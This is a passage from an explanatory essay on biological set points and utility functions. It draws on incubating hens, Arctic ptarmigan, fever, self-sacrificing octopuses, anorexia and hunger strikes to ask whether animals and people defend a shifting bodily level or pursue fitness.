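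These cases are evidence against organisms calculating fitness afresh for each decision. They are compatible with maximising expected utility, since a utility function can assign value to sweetness, large eggs or polarised light, but equally compatible with separate reflexes that involve no comparison of options. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require testing how the animal responds to trade-offs and gambles, which observations of its response to a car or a beer bottle don't show.

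### Failing to defend a level or defending a new one

An animal that loses weight may be failing to maintain its weight, or it may be maintaining a lower one. *Rheostasis* (Mrosovsky, 1990) distinguishes the two by checking whether the body still resists disturbances. If it does, but returns the variable to a different value from before, the defended level has changed.

Incubating birds provide some of the best evidence. Junglefowl hens, the wild relatives of domestic chickens, lose 10 to 15 per cent of their weight while sitting on their eggs. Biologists used to attribute this loss to the strain of nesting and the difficulty of leaving to feed. Two tests distinguish this explanation from the alternatives.

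| Explanation | Food within reach of the nest | Food returned after a period without any |
|---|---|---|
| The hen is hungry but can't leave the eggs | She eats and keeps her weight | She eats back toward her weight before incubation |
| She no longer regulates her weight | She may still lose weight | She doesn't make up the loss |
| She defends a level that falls each day | She still loses weight | She returns to the weight expected for that day |

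Incubating hens with food within reach ate little and kept losing weight, although a loss of 10 per cent makes other chickens eat and even work for food. In the other test, experimenters took away the hens' food for six days. When they returned it, the hens ate more than usual and regained about the weight of undisturbed hens at the same stage of incubation. This happened both early and late in incubation, so the weight the hens defend seems to fall gradually. Both results match the last row of the table.

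Birds that are not nesting can also be tested by withholding food and then returning it. Svalbard ptarmigan, which are Arctic grouse, can be about 30 per cent fat in autumn. They lose this fat over the winter, even in captivity with unlimited food. When food was returned after about a week without it in December, they ate enough to regain the normal weight for that time of year.

The weight that a rat's body defends, its set point, can also be estimated from hoarding. The further a rat is below its set point, the more food it carries home, so the estimate is the weight at which hoarding would fall to zero. On average, this is within about 5 per cent of the weight of rats that feed freely. In females, it is lower during the fertile phase of the cycle than at other times.

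Mrosovsky uses "set point" only to describe this behaviour, which balancing loops could also produce. He also distinguishes animals that passed such tests from those that only seemed likely to pass. Red deer stags lose weight during the autumn rut even though grass is available, and captive stags do so even with unlimited food and little opportunity to breed. Cichlid fish that carry their young in their mouths don't eat the young. A lower set point is plausible in both cases, but nobody had tested whether the animals resisted further weight loss.

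The case is weaker for bull seals, which become emaciated while they guard females on land. Their food is in the sea, and a bull that left to feed could lose his mates to a rival, so he may stay even though he is hungry the whole time. Mrosovsky replies that underfed people lose interest in sex, so a bull that felt starved would probably not keep trying to breed. This is an argument by analogy, and offering food to a fasting bull would be a better test.

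His examples can't show how often animals give up a defended level, because he collected them to show that such changes occur. Many of the same animals defend a steady weight for the rest of the year.

### Fever, exercise and heat

Fever and exercise both raise body temperature, but seem to do so in different ways. The physiologist Michel Cabanac used people's sense of pleasure to tell them apart. When a fever begins, heat that was unpleasant becomes pleasant, as it does for someone who is too cold. During exercise, cooler skin becomes more pleasant once the body's core begins to warm. A feverish person therefore seems to be defending a higher temperature, while a runner is still defending the usual one and can't lose heat fast enough.

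Drugs that block prostaglandins, chemical messengers involved in fever, reduce fever but not the rise in body temperature from exercise. Mrosovsky considers the distinction between the two probable but not settled, because hard exercise may also release substances that cause fever.

Giving up its usual temperature for a higher one can help an animal survive an infection. In 1975 Matthew Kluger and colleagues infected desert iguanas with bacteria and kept them at different temperatures. More of the lizards survived at feverish temperatures than at the normal one. A dehydrated camel also lets its temperature rise during the day, which saves the water it would have used to cool itself. A drive model with several needs could predict both cases, so neither shows that the animal has a goal beyond its own survival.

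### Breeding at the expense of the body

The incubating hen's lower set point helps her eggs more than her body, but when experimenters kept her food away for too long, she left the eggs more often and finally deserted them. Snow geese, which nest in the Arctic with barely enough reserves to last through incubation, are slower to leave, and some starve to death on the nest.

A goose that starves on the nest may still have followed a good rule. Suppose her present brood is worth one surviving offspring, she can expect three more in later years, and the brood dies if she does. If she deserts, her reproductive value is 3. If she stays and has a probability r of starving, it is 4(1 − r). She should stay as long as r is below 25 per cent, so some geese following the best rule would die on the nest. An observer who saw only the geese that died could conclude that the rule was a mistake.

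Some animals have so little prospect of breeding again that they do better to spend everything at once. Every male antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, dies soon after his first mating season, when high levels of stress hormones damage his body. If an animal that holds back produces b offspring each season and survives to the next with probability s, it can expect this many over its life:

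b + sb + s²b + … = b / (1 − s)

With a 5 per cent chance of surviving, the total is about 1.05b, so a fatal effort is worthwhile if it increases this season's offspring by a little over 5 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance, the total is 5b, and a fatal effort would have to produce five times as many offspring.

A female octopus usually stops eating while she looks after her only clutch of eggs, and then dies. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, a pair of small hormone-producing organs, from brooding females. The females abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived much longer. They were therefore still physically able to feed and recover, and a signal from the glands had been preventing it.

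These animals let themselves decline even though they have food or could seek it, so a fixed bodily state cannot be their highest goal. A utility function defined only over the state of the body cannot explain the octopus's behaviour unless the theorist moves the set point to death. The behaviour is easy to explain if fitness is the quantity that selection maximises. This does not mean that the octopus values its offspring, because a hormone that stops it eating can produce the same behaviour.

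### People who starve themselves

Anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people eat too little to maintain a healthy weight, raises the same question as the incubating hen, which is whether the body has begun to defend a lower weight. Slate Star Codex's *Anorexia And Metabolic Set Point* (2017) speculates that long dieting may cause this change, which would help to explain why patients who want to recover find it so hard to gain weight. A few patients say they never feel hungry, which would fit a lower set point. More often, according to Slate Star Codex, they do feel hungry but are horrified by their fatness, even when they understand that they are thin. Their hunger suggests that the body is still defending a higher weight and that something else is overriding this defence. Returning food settled the question for the hens, but it can't for these patients, because the same horror would stop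 a hungry patient from eating.

Hunger strikers deliberately override hunger. In 1981, ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died after 46 to 73 days without food, in a campaign to be treated as political prisoners. A participant in the forum debate pointed out that such deaths show people can put a cause ahead of their bodily needs.

Hunger strikes don't show that the striker has no utility function. Suppose a prisoner assigns a utility of 1 to living with the demands met, 0.6 to living without them, and 0 to dying in a failed strike. If he expects the strike either to succeed or to kill him, it is worth more to him than giving in when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If he also values dying for the cause, he will accept worse odds. A striker who stops when he gets an acceptable offer behaves as this account predicts, but one who would refuse any offer, however good, is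 harder to explain.

Political fasts and martyrdoms are less directly linked to fitness than the octopus's behaviour is. Selection can favour a fatal sacrifice for close relatives, such as one that loses a person two future children but gives their full brothers and sisters more than four extra children. But most of the people who benefit from a political fast or a martyrdom are not close relatives. Loyalty and a good name may have helped people's ancestors to find allies and mates, in which case a martyr is pursuing a proxy goal beyond the point where it serves fitness, as the oystercatcher does with the giant egg. This explanation is plausible but easy to invent after the fact, and testing it would require evidence that the same motives lead people to have more descendants in more ordinary circumstances.
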